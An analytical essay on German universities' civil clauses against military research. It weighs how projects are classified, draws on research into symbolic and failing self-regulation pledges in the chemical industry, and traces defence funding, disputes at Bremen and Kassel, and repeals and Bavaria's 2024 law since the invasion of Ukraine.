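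Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl take from Holzner and Firges four questions for judging a project before it starts, covering its funding, topic, results and publication. They treat civilian and military research as a continuum and the questions as a rough guide to where a project falls on it.

Suppose a university group develops a ground sensor that picks up the faint movements of people trapped under rubble. A civilian rescue agency pays for the first project. The defence ministry then offers to pay for a second, either through a grant that lets the group choose its own research or through a contract for a sensor that detects approaching soldiers.

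| Question | Rescue agency's grant | Defence ministry's grant | Defence ministry's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Civilian agency | Defence ministry | Defence ministry |
| Who sets the topic? | The group | The group | The ministry |
| Who controls the results? | The university | The university | The ministry |
| Who decides on publication? | The group | The group | The ministry |

Under these questions, the rescue agency's project is clearly civilian, even though an army could build its own sensor from the published papers, and the contract is clearly military, even though a rescue team might later buy the product. Judging by possible use would not give a clear answer in either case.

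The defence ministry's grant is harder to classify because the four questions have no set weights. If the source of the money decides, the project is military, although the group may be doing exactly what it did before. If control decides, the project is civilian, and a university with a civil clause could take a good deal of defence money. This problem has come up in Germany, where at least 22 universities and research institutes received more than $10 million from the Pentagon between 2000 and 2013, according to the Humanistische Union. The University of Bremen spoke of purely civilian basic research, while the Humanistische Union considered American military funding especially problematic.

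Even the individual answers can be unclear. If the ministry invites proposals on vibration sensors and the group writes its own, both have helped to set the topic. If the contract lets the ministry block a publication but it never does, whether the ministry controls publication depends on whether one goes by the contract or by practice. The source of funding may also be a weaker sign of whether research is military than it used to be, since the European Commission announced in 2025 that the European Innovation Council, a civilian funder, would invest in dual-use technologies.

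A deeper difficulty is that the four questions are about control, while Stache's reply was about purpose. The two usually coincide, but a defence ministry could commission, own and keep secret a sensor for clearing landmines. All four answers would be military, yet many supporters of civil clauses would probably welcome the project. Hufen, who opposes general bans on military research, offers some support for looking at control. He thinks users are normally responsible for how they use a result, but that a researcher may share that responsibility in contract research.

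Someone therefore has to decide the mixed cases. Hubig wanted university committees to build up standards from one project to the next, much as judges develop case law. In 2016, the University of Passau created a committee that advises researchers who ask about security-related risks. The staff initiative Zivile Universität Kassel went further in *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, demanding an elected committee with its own budget and the power to bind the university. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl do not think voluntary advice threatens academic freedom, but researchers are free to ignore it. A committee that could stop a project would face the same constitutional objections as the clause itself.

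## The case that a promise alone cannot hold

Opponents who think civil clauses hold research back and supporters who want to keep them both assume that the clauses have an effect. Two theories cast doubt on this, and neither depends on whether the restrictions are a good idea. The first is that most institutions adopt such rules to gain approval and never change what they do. The second is that an institution may make its promise sincerely but drop it because its rivals have not made the same promise. Most of the evidence for both theories comes from companies, so it can only suggest what to look for at universities.

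### Rules adopted for approval

*Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), is the classic account of symbolic adoption. Earlier researchers had found that organisations often break their own rules and don't carry out their decisions, yet formal rules and departments kept multiplying. Meyer and Rowan explained this by the need for outside support. Funders, regulators and the public trust an organisation that has the policies they expect of a responsible one, whether or not the policies work. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Companies pay for econometric analyses that perhaps no one reads or believes, because having them reassures investors.

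Rules written to satisfy outsiders often fit badly with daily work. Applying them strictly would hamper that work, and dropping them would lose outsiders' support. Organisations therefore tend to keep the rule and the work apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers state goals vaguely, leave the work to professionals they do not supervise closely, and avoid collecting data on results. They also minimise inspection or turn it into a ritual, because it could reveal the gap between rule and practice. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept an organisation's credentials at face value.

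This does not have to involve fraud. Meyer and Rowan think people in such organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they take no position on whether decoupling is harmful overall. A university senate may believe in the civil clause it votes for, even if the university never appoints anyone to apply it.

Decoupling is likely in research because outsiders find the work hard to judge. A promise not to do something can also require no change in what an institution does, at least until someone proposes a project that would break it. The vague peace goals that Joachim Krause dismissed fit the theory. So does the lack of a review committee at Kassel, but a university might also do without a committee because it trusts its professors. A better test would measure what institutions did before and after they made a promise, and compare them with others that made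 none.

### The chemical industry's promise

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, ran such a test on Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust.

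Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

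King and Lenox used the US government's inventory of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, which gave them data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these, 130 firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level, then compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved.

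The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same branch, and more of them worked in dirty branches. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, a small difference given that the yearly change in a firm's score had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The difference was statistically significant until King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between firms. That stricter test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

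King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. The gap was smaller at the level of individual plants, where the rate rose by about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. One explanation they offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it.

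Members did become cleaner, as the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But firms that had made no promise improved at least as much. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked worse than they were. The models also explained only a small part of the variation between firms.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a harsher conclusion about a similar period. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. If firms had joined only symbolically, membership should have made no difference. The increase suggests that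 some firms used membership as cover. King and Lenox had warned that outsiders put less pressure on a firm once it has joined, which allows it to make less effort.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report more direct evidence of decoupling. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, two years after the association introduced voluntary peer review, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

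But Li and colleagues also review research that found fewer accidents at members' plants in the programme's early years. They suggest that safety rules are in a plant's own interest. An explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Institutions probably find it easier to keep a promise when they already have good reason to do what they promised.

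### What outside audits add

Some codes with outside auditors have done better. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment, and plants must pass an audit each year to stay certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 certified US plants with more than 3,500 others. The average plant breached air pollution rules in about 11 per cent of the months in 2000 and 2001. After adjusting for which plants chose to join, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced that share by nearly 8 percentage points. They suspected that audits discouraged deliberate violations, but had no direct evidence. Another analysis, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified plants also cut their emissions more than others.

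From 2005, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme required members to be certified by independent auditors, under a system modelled on ISO 14001. If a lack of outside checks had been the main problem, members should then have started to improve faster than non-members. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

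One likely reason is that the auditors checked companies' procedures. Vidovic and colleagues explained in a 2013 draft of their study that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require a particular level of emissions. A university could pass a similar audit of its civil clause by showing that it had an ethics committee, even if the committee never rejected a project.

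It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. In a two-year trial with 473 plants, the researchers put 233 under a new system. According to the evaluation organisation 3ie, auditors in the new system were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks of their reports. In the second year they also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. These plants were subject to legal limits, so the trial does not show that honest audits are enough when a promise is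 voluntary.

Other research suggests that someone has to act on what an audit finds. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that how far certified firms in China complied depended partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers. In the United States, Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities were more likely to carry out their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had poor records. But facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat.

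King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory body twice passed its own assessments of members to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator inspected the operator and ordered a shutdown. No such regulator backs a civil clause unless a state puts the clause into law, as Bremen did. Military research also has no public inventory comparable to the one for toxic releases, though registers of third-party funding come closest.

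### When rivals do not share the promise

The other sceptical theory allows for sincere promises. It draws on the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 work on collective action, which King and Lenox also use. In a large group, each member can enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it, so the group needs penalties to make members contribute. A small group may manage without penalties, especially if one member gains enough from the benefit to bear most of the cost. In the chemical industry, that member might be a company as large as DuPont. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each firm less reason to do its part.

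A simple model makes the argument more precise. An institution keeps its promise as long as

L + sR > G

Here G is what the institution would gain by breaking the promise, such as a grant. L is what it would lose if people saw it break the promise. R is the good the restraint would do if every institution held back, and s is the share of rivals that do. If half of them hold back, the restraint does half as much good.

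Suppose a university has five rivals and four of them hold back, so s is 0.8. Let L be 2, R be 10 and G be 5, in any common unit. All the numbers in this example are invented. The left side is then 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10, which is well above 5, so the university keeps its promise. The table shows what happens if the offer grows while the same number of rivals hold back, and if rivals stop holding back while the offer stays the same.

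| Situation | L | s | R | L + sR | G | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Offer grows | 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Offer grows again | 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Two rivals give up | 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| A third gives up | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | No |

In the last row, the university breaks its promise even though nobody has offered it more money. The two pressures also add together, so when only two rivals are still holding back, the university would break its promise for an offer of 7, which it would have turned down at the start.

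One defection can also set off others. Imagine six institutions with the same L and R as before, but with gains from breaking the promise of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. While they all hold back, the left side is 12 for each of them, so only the institution with a gain of 13 breaks its promise. Each of the others then has only four rivals still holding back, which lowers the left side to 10, so the institution with a gain of 11 breaks its promise too. Each further defection lowers the left side by another 2 and leads the next institution to defect, until all six have done so. Five of the six would have kept their promises if everyone else had. A funder could therefore end all six promises by making one very large offer to one institution.

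A sanction increases L, the loss from breaking the promise. If L had been 4 instead of 2, the left side would have started at 14 and nobody would have left. But a sanction only works if someone notices the breach. If the chance of that is one in four, an institution weighing its options will count a loss of 4 as only 1. Decoupling makes a breach harder to see, which connects the two sceptical theories.

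Larger grants increase G, and better basic funding should reduce it. A security threat can change both sides of the inequality. It may bring larger offers, which raise G, and it may lead the public to admire an institution for dropping its promise, which shrinks L and can even make it negative.

### What the model leaves out

The model overstates an institution's incentive to keep its promise, because it counts sR as lost when the promise is broken. A university that accepts a defence contract still benefits if the others go on refusing. By Olson's reasoning, the university would weigh G only against L and the small difference its own restraint makes. The formula is more realistic if one breach would soon lead to others, or if the institution values being part of a common effort.

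The model also leaves out conviction. Ernst Schmachtenberg only wanted armaments research kept out of universities like his own, so he would not have minded if other institutes took it on and s fell. The model could add conviction to the left side as a fixed amount that does not depend on rivals. In the last row of the table, a conviction worth 2 would raise the left side from 4 to 6, enough for the promise to hold.

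The risk of losing staff can push an institution to keep its promise or to break it. Some staff may leave if it breaks the promise. Others may leave because the promise stops them from taking money that a rival would let them accept.

An institution also rarely knows what its rivals are doing, so it acts on its own estimate of s. A false rumour of defections could end a promise that everyone was still keeping, and secret defections could leave one institution holding back almost alone. Checks on rivals would help with both problems. Finally, the model does not cover override, which leaves the institution no choice.

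### What each theory predicts

Both theories predict that a promise with no checks or penalties will eventually fail, so a lapse is not evidence for one over the other. They differ on what happens before and after the lapse.

| Evidence | If the promise was symbolic | If rivals or larger offers ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects refused while it was in force | Few or none | Some, at a real cost |
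| Attitude to inspection | The institution avoids it | The institution accepts it and wants rivals inspected too |
| Timing of the lapse | When the promise stops winning approval | After rivals give up or the offer grows |
| Research after the lapse | Much the same as before | The restricted work soon begins or expands |

An institution would be evidence against both theories if it kept refusing large offers after most of its rivals had accepted them, and if it faced no heavy penalty for giving in. The most likely explanation for its refusal would be conviction.

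The timing of a dropped promise is often hard to interpret, because public approval, available funding and rivals' behaviour can all change within months of a shock such as the invasion of Ukraine. Refused projects are better evidence, although a university that never received a military offer would have none to report, even if it fully intended to keep its clause. The reasons an institution gives for dropping a promise are the weakest evidence of the three, because an institution that never meant to keep it can also blame its rivals.

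## Whether German civil clauses limited research before 2022

### How the clauses spread

For 25 years only a few German universities had civil clauses, and then dozens adopted one within five years. How they adopted the clauses gives a first indication of whether they meant to change anything.

Bremen's academic senate resolved on 14 May 1986 to reject any part in research with a military use or aim, and called on members of the university to turn down topics and money that could serve armaments. On 26 June 1991 it added that newly appointed staff should do no military research at Bremen and should not come from armaments research. It confirmed both resolutions on 25 January 2012. The University of Bremen's *Civilian Clause Confirmed* (2012) supports the 1991 and 2012 dates, though some accounts give 1992 and 2020. The mistaken 2020 date probably comes from a conference website of that year,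 where the university reposted its announcement.

Konstanz followed on 16 January 1991, just before the Gulf War began. Its senate declared that armaments research, particularly on weapons of mass destruction, had no place at the university and would have none in future. Dortmund and the Technical University of Berlin also adopted clauses that year. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl put the total at about ten around 2000. *Liste aktueller Zivilklauseln sortiert nach dem Datum ihres Bestehens* (2018), by the campaign network Hochschulen für den Frieden, has only six from before 2001, plus Kiel, which the campaigners included because its motto since 1665 has been that peace is the greatest good.

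The movement revived in 2009 over a merger in Karlsruhe between a university and a nuclear research centre. The centre's statutes had allowed only peaceful purposes since 1956, and the university had no such rule. Campaigners wanted a clause for the whole institution, but the existing one continued to cover only the nuclear part. The weekly Jungle World reported that Karlsruhe researchers were working with the German army on unmanned land vehicles. Campaigners formed their national network two years later.

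The list has 49 institutions that first adopted a clause between 2011 and 2015. This matches the estimate of Klaus Boehnke, a social scientist in Bremen, who told Times Higher Education (*Cyber agency puts German universities' pacifism dilemma in focus*, 2018) that close to 50 had signed up in those years. Boehnke attributed the surge to the discovery that defence departments, above all the American one, were funding seemingly civilian research with military applications. The best-known reports of this funding, by NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung, appeared on 25 November 2013.

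The dates support that explanation only in part. Ten of the 49 had adopted their clauses before the reports appeared. Another 30 were in North Rhine-Westphalia and adopted theirs in 2015, after a state law required them to set out their contribution to a peaceful world. One of the remaining nine was Marburg, where the broadcaster DW reported that scientists had used money from the US Department of Defense to study how desert locusts navigate. A year later, the university's senate adopted rules that direct researchers to consult a ranking of the largest arms manufacturers when they choose partners.

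The 30 institutions with civil clauses in North Rhine-Westphalia include two music colleges and two art academies. These four were never likely to develop weapons, so they gave up nothing by adopting a clause.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of German civil clauses in early 2014 differed widely. Joachim Krause, writing in Forschung & Lehre, found five among more than 450 institutions, the Humanistische Union counted 14, and the campaigners' list has 26 dated up to that point.

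Krause's five universities were apparently the ones he names as having clauses: Bremen, Frankfurt, Münster, Darmstadt and the Technical University of Berlin. He had a reason to exclude general peace goals, but he also left out Dortmund and Konstanz, which ruled out military research more plainly than Münster did, and Kassel, which had adopted almost the same sentence as Darmstadt three months earlier. Five is therefore too low even by his own standard. Of the 26 rules on the campaigners' list, 12 mention military, armaments or civilian purposes and the other 14 mention only peace or responsibility, so a dozen is a fair count for that time.

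The same problem affects the figure of more than 60 for 2018. The list has 64 entries, including Cologne. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl write that Cologne decided against military research in 2012, but Krause names it among the universities that resisted a clause. Under its 2015 rules, the university is to contribute to peace by working independently of demands from outside science. A professor could cite that wording to oppose either a defence contract or a civil clause.

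### From a ban to a wish for peace

Horn (2012), in *Wissenschaft folgt dem Freiheitsgebot*, distinguished between civil clauses that ban military research, those that require military projects to be reported, and those that only appeal to researchers. These types differ a good deal in how a university could apply them.

| University | What the senate or assembly adopted | Arrangements for checking |
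|---|---|---|
| TU Berlin, 1991 | No contracts or grants for research relevant to armaments | Applicants declare that a project is not military and must prove it in case of doubt |
| Bremen, 1986 | Rejection of all research with a military use or aim | None |
| Darmstadt, 2012 | Exclusively peaceful goals; research "should" serve civilian purposes | The ethics commission worked out a detailed procedure |
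| Kassel, 2013 | Almost the same sentence as Darmstadt | None |
| Göttingen, 2013 | A commitment to peace and justice in the world | Researchers report military projects to the leadership, which informs the senate once a year |

Berlin's resolution was the most practical. If an applicant could not remove the doubts about a project, the university would not manage the money or sign employment contracts for staff paid from it.

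Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl use Göttingen as an example of a clause that states only general purposes. The sentence they quote is vague, but the same senate decision of February 2013 also required researchers to report dual-use projects, though only if they could foresee military use of the results. Göttingen's text was thus weaker than Bremen's, but the university had a better chance of finding out what its researchers were doing. At Hochschule Ostwestfalen-Lippe, a small university of applied sciences, the 2015 rules required staff to check every outside contract for peaceful and civilian aims before anyone signed it.

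In 2012 Burmester asked in the title of a book chapter whether civil clauses were a watchdog without teeth. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl draw on the chapter to argue that universities which never define peace end up with clauses that only call for civilian aims. Most of the clauses came after Burmester's chapter, and the many generally worded ones from 2015 make the question more pressing.

### Four defects at Kassel

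Kassel's senate adopted its civil clause on 4 December 2013. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl report four criticisms of it from Holzner and Firges. To illustrate them, suppose an arms manufacturer offers an engineering professor at Kassel a contract to improve a sensor for military vehicles.

The professor could argue that this contract is a justified exception, because Kassel's clause says that research "should" serve civilian purposes. Hubig had wanted Darmstadt to allow such exceptions, provided that researchers justified them openly.

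No effective rule required the University of Kassel to disclose its outside funding, so colleagues and students might never hear of a contract. The university also had no committee to review concerns about a contract or to advise professors who were unsure whether a project complied with the civil clause.

As a result, nobody could check whether researchers complied. After ten years, a clause they had obeyed would look the same as one they had ignored, or one that no arms manufacturer had ever tested. This is why the critics thought such a clause had only symbolic value.

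The soft wording of Kassel's clause was probably the least of these problems. Darmstadt's clause was softly worded too, and the university had a commission to consider exceptions. If Kassel's senate had written "must" and changed nothing else, the professor's contract would have broken the clause more clearly, but people at the university would have been no more likely to find out about it.

### Two disputes in Bremen

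Bremen's clause was much stricter, yet researchers there did not always follow it. *Ein Signal für den globalen Frieden* (2012), a motion by the youth organisation of Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Bremen, says that press reports and public pressure forced the university's leadership to admit at least a dozen cases of armaments research between 2003 and 2011. The youth organisation wanted a stricter law, so it had an interest in a high number. Still, an admission by the university is better evidence that a clause was not followed than anything known about Kassel.

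By then the clause was already under pressure. In 2010 the university set up a ten-year chair in space research with money from the founders of the space company OHB. The students' committee, AStA der Universität Bremen (2010), saw the chair as one more breach of the clause. In a text, the state parliament then invited the university to "generalise" the resolution of 1986 and adapt it to the times. The committee feared that this would make room for a professorship paid for by an arms company (AStA der Universität Bremen, 2011). In June 2011 the rector announced that he wanted to change the clause, which alarmed the committee (AStA der Universität Bremen, 2011).

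In January 2012, about 200 students and supporters marched to a meeting of the University of Bremen's academic senate, where 18 of the 22 members voted to keep the civil clause, three abstained and one voted against. The new text was softer than the 1986 version, although the AStA der Universität Bremen welcomed the decision as a confirmation of the original (*AStA begrüßt Entscheidung im Akademischen Senat zum Erhalt der Zivilklausel*, 2012). In 1986 the senate had told university members to reject topics and money that could serve armaments. The new text told them to discuss these publicly and reject them "where need be".

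Streibl, who helped draft the new text, described the clause in *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel* (2012). The university's legal office called it a moral appeal without sanctions, and the rector told the senate that professors who broke it would face no disciplinary action. Streibl thought it could still have effects, because the leadership would have to protect staff who refused to join a military project and could deny that project any extra university money. Streibl also reported that parts of the university had for years raised the clause when appointing professors and talking to possible partners. If so, it may have discouraged military work before anyone proposed a project, which would leave no refusals to count.

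The 2016 dispute over Hochschule Bremen's computing course with the armed forces was about the meaning of "peaceful". Students complained that the cooperation made a mockery of the civil clause, and in February 2017 the party Die Linke questioned the state government about it. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl place the dispute at the University of Bremen, but the documents they cite concern the Hochschule.

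The government defended the course by saying that the armed forces act within the constitution and keep the peace, if necessary by military means. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl call this answer rather self-contradictory. Bernd Hoppe, the lawyer who read "peaceful" as non-military, based his opinion on how the clause came about.

Hoppe's reading fits the Hochschule's clause better. In 2012 its senate rejected projects with a military use or aim, so a military purpose could hardly count as peaceful. But his opinion was not binding, and the course went ahead. The armed forces took six places in 2016 and five in 2017, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Rüstungsrelevante Forschung an öffentlichen Hochschulen* (2018), a written answer from the federal government. It also states that such courses include no armaments research. The case therefore clearly shows the clause being reinterpreted, but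 it is weak evidence on whether the clause limited research.

### Universities that took military money

The usual figure for the Pentagon money reported in November 2013 is more than $10 million since 2000, but *German universities use Pentagon research cash* (Cleaver, 2013) gives the sum in euros, and Times Higher Education starts the period in 2010. The dollar figure, counted from 2000, is more reliable. It also appears in the questions that members of parliament put to the government a month later (Deutscher Bundestag, *Aufträge von US-Militärs an öffentliche Hochschulen und Forschungseinrichtungen*, 2013).

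Those questions were about specific grants. Bremen had received about $295,000 in three grants to study signals from the upper atmosphere. Würzburg, which had no clause, had received about $3.2 million, mostly for semiconductor and quantum physics. LMU Munich, which also had no clause, received about $850,000 between 2000 and 2013, according to the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wissenschaft und Kunst (2019), and more than half of it paid for work on less polluting explosives.

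Bremen's project looks harmless by comparison, and the clause may have kept its researchers away from explosives. But the university took money from a foreign military despite its resolution to take no part in research with a military use.

Funding from the German defence ministry is better documented. The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2013), a group that campaigns against militarisation, examined a government answer naming 26 universities with such funding and found that four had civil clauses: Tübingen, Rostock, Göttingen and Konstanz. Tübingen was due to receive €66,000 for military medicine, from a budget line reserved for research of predominantly military interest.

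The government's 2018 answer to the Bundestag gives yearly sums for 37 universities, colleges and university hospitals. The table shows the totals for some of these institutions over the four complete years, alongside the Pentagon grants.

| University | Rule | Defence ministry, 2014–2017 | Pentagon grants in the 2013 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU Berlin | Ban on armaments research | None | None |
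| Bremen | Ban on military research | None | About $295,000 |
| Konstanz | Ban on armaments research | About €367,000 | None |
| Darmstadt | Civilian purposes | None | About $296,000 |
| Kassel | Civilian purposes | None | None |
| Göttingen | Peace, with a duty to report | None | None |
| Rostock | Peaceful purposes | About €796,000 | None |
| Hannover | No clause | About €4.4 million | None |
| Würzburg | No clause | None | About $3.2 million |

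Darmstadt's Pentagon grants may be older than its clause of 2012, because the questions give no dates for them.

Of the 12 institutions whose rules mentioned military, armaments or civilian purposes in early 2014, only Konstanz received ministry money in these years. This fits with explicit clauses having worked, but most German institutions received none, with or without a clause. Stuttgart and Dresden, two large technical universities without clauses, are also missing from the government's table. Hannover's large total suggests that the ministry concentrated its funding on a few institutions, so a university's absence may only mean that it lacked the right specialists.

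Changes in funding over time are more informative, but they don't settle whether the clauses had an effect. Göttingen had ministry funding in 2013, introduced its duty to report that February, and received nothing from 2014 to 2017, which is consistent with an effect of the clause. Tübingen's funding also ended after 2013, but its clause was already three years old by then and had not prevented the grant. The funding may have ended at both universities because the projects were finished.

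In North Rhine-Westphalia, the generally worded peace clauses of 2015 made no visible difference. Five of the institutions that had adopted one took ministry money in 2016 or 2017. At Duisburg-Essen the sum rose from about €11,000 in 2014 to €251,000 in 2017. The state's universities also received American grants. *Pentagon funding German university research* (Winter, 2019) cites an analysis by the magazine Der Spiegel, which counted 260 Pentagon grants to German institutions since 2008, worth $21.7 million in total. RWTH Aachen received $530,000 of this for work on quantum computing. The state's universities replied that they did no armaments research, and the wording of their clauses made it easy for them to say so.

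On this evidence, an explicit ban may have kept some defence money out of a handful of universities, but a general commitment to peace did not. The sums also leave out unpaid cooperation. Chemists at Darmstadt worked without a contract with the armed forces' materials institute on the fibres that form when carbon-fibre plastics burn. Darmstadt's ethics commission would consider whether this work served a civilian purpose only if someone asked it to.

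### Refused projects and missing records

Refusals would be better evidence than funding totals, but few people have reported any. In 2013 members of parliament asked the government which Pentagon projects universities had turned down because of their civil clauses. The government named none and answered that such decisions were up to the researchers and universities. Neitzel and Rieck mention refusals but don't name the universities. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl give no example of a review committee rejecting a project, and the Passau committee they describe was only two years old. Records from Darmstadt's ethics commission would be the most useful, because it had both a civil clause and a procedure for applying it.

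People who knew the field disagreed about how much the clauses mattered. Boehnke, a pacifist, told Times Higher Education that they existed only "on paper" unless outsiders called out researchers who took defence money. Carlo Masala, a professor at the armed forces' university in Munich, joked that he liked the clauses because they took his competitors out of the running. He also thought students' unions would block even research on treating traumatised soldiers, but the armed forces' trauma centre worked with the universities of Cologne and Bochum, both on the campaigners' list.

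A defence ministry spokesman said in the same article that the ministry totally respected the clauses. If its officials therefore avoided universities with strict clauses, those universities would have had few offers to refuse, and the clauses would have limited research without anyone invoking them.

Checking this would require a list of offers, and even the list of accepted projects is secret. In 2018 the government classified the projects but published the sums for each university. By 2021 it had classified the sums too, because it said they could reveal gaps in the armed forces' capabilities, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Rüstungsrelevante Forschungen an öffentlichen Hochschulen und außerhochschulischen Forschungseinrichtungen* (2021). The government also had no statistics on civil clauses and knew nothing of foreign military funding at universities. Other totals are too broad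 to help. The World Socialist Web Site's *German expenditure for weapons research has more than doubled since 2010* (2014) cites an official total of more than €390 million in defence ministry contracts over four years, but this combines universities with research institutes.

Lower Saxony was an exception. Its science ministry listed security and military projects at the state's universities since 2000 in *Sicherheitstechnische und militärische Forschungsprojekte an niedersächsischen Hochschulen seit 2000* (MWK Niedersachsen, 2013). In one €42,318 project at Braunschweig, psychologists evaluated a programme to support the relationships of soldiers sent abroad. Krause called the state's plan for a database of military projects unconstitutional and warned that it would lead to bullying of researchers. Yet his claim that fears of militarisation were baseless depended on such figures, and with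 more of them he could have tested whether the clauses he opposed had stopped any research.

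## How German civil clauses have been repealed and overridden since 2022

### Civil clauses in state law

Each German state's higher education law can require universities to have a civil clause, leave the choice to them or forbid it. Times Higher Education's *Warning as Germany urged to revisit military research bar* (2024) reported that five of the 16 states had the principle in law in March 2024, without listing them. Bremen's 2015 law, which commits research, teaching and study to exclusively peaceful purposes, originated in a motion by the Green politician Henrike Müller.

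North Rhine-Westphalia had already dropped its civil clause on 1 October 2019, when an amended higher education act took effect. The clause, a duty to contribute to a peaceful world, had prompted 30 institutions to adopt their own in 2015. *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026), by the Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn, reprints what the students said at the time. They liked the act's general aim of moving powers from the state to the universities but regretted losing the clause, which they thought had kept universities from doing military research. They overestimated its effect, since defence ministry funding at Duisburg-Essen had grown more than twentyfold between 2014 and 2017.

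The repeal removed a requirement but left universities free to have their own clauses. It came more than two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so at least one state gave up its clause without a new threat.

### Federal advice after the invasion

The federal government does not write university constitutions, so it has to rely on advice and money. In 2024 its expert commission on research and innovation called for a rethink of the separation between civilian and military research, citing "increasing global threats". The commission also made an economic argument that would apply in peacetime too. The United States and Israel deliberately encourage results to pass between the two sectors, and the commission believed that both sectors perform better for it.

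Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, welcomed the debate. But a spokesperson for the German Rectors' Conference told Times Higher Education that the benefits were hard to predict, and that changes to funding must not create a kind of obligation to do military research.

Gerald Kirchner, who headed a centre for science and peace research at the University of Hamburg, doubted that military funding would come. After decades of separation, he said, German universities mostly lack the competence for military research and do not attract its funders. If he is right, repealing a clause will bring in little money at first. He also predicted severe conflicts between professors and students.

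The debate also reached DESY, where the directors' June 2024 question led to protests as well as the petition. The laboratory's guiding principles commit it to research that is peaceful and serves civil society, and Altmann and colleagues still described them as in force in their 2025 collection. DESY belongs to the Helmholtz Association of large research centres, so the pressure was not confined to universities.

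### Bavaria's act of July 2024

Bavaria went much further than the federal advice. Its act to promote the Bundeswehr, dated 23 July 2024, took effect on 1 August (Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2024). Most of its provisions are unrelated to research. They bring army officers into political education at schools, relax building and monument rules on military land, and give defence special weight in regional planning.

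Under the law, universities should work with the armed forces, and they must do so if the state's science ministry finds, at the armed forces' request, that national security requires it. The law also allows research results to serve the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies, and it prohibits anyone from restricting research to civilian uses.

No Bavarian university had a civil clause, so the ban changed no existing rule and only prevented future clauses. Like the civil clauses that music colleges in North Rhine-Westphalia had adopted in 2015, it let the legislature show where it stood while giving up little.

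The ban may also be narrower than it sounds, since the state government argued in court that it covers only a total exclusion of military research or use. A university, it said, may still declare non-military research its focus. On that reading, a general commitment to peace like Göttingen's would probably be lawful in Bavaria, while a ban on military research like Bremen's would not.

Markus Blume, the Bavarian science minister, presented the act as a success in an interview with Der Spiegel. According to the news site osna.fm, he counted 26 new research projects since it took effect, almost double the previous number. Six of the state's 33 universities were working with the Bundeswehr, in fields such as AI, cybersecurity, robotics and drones.

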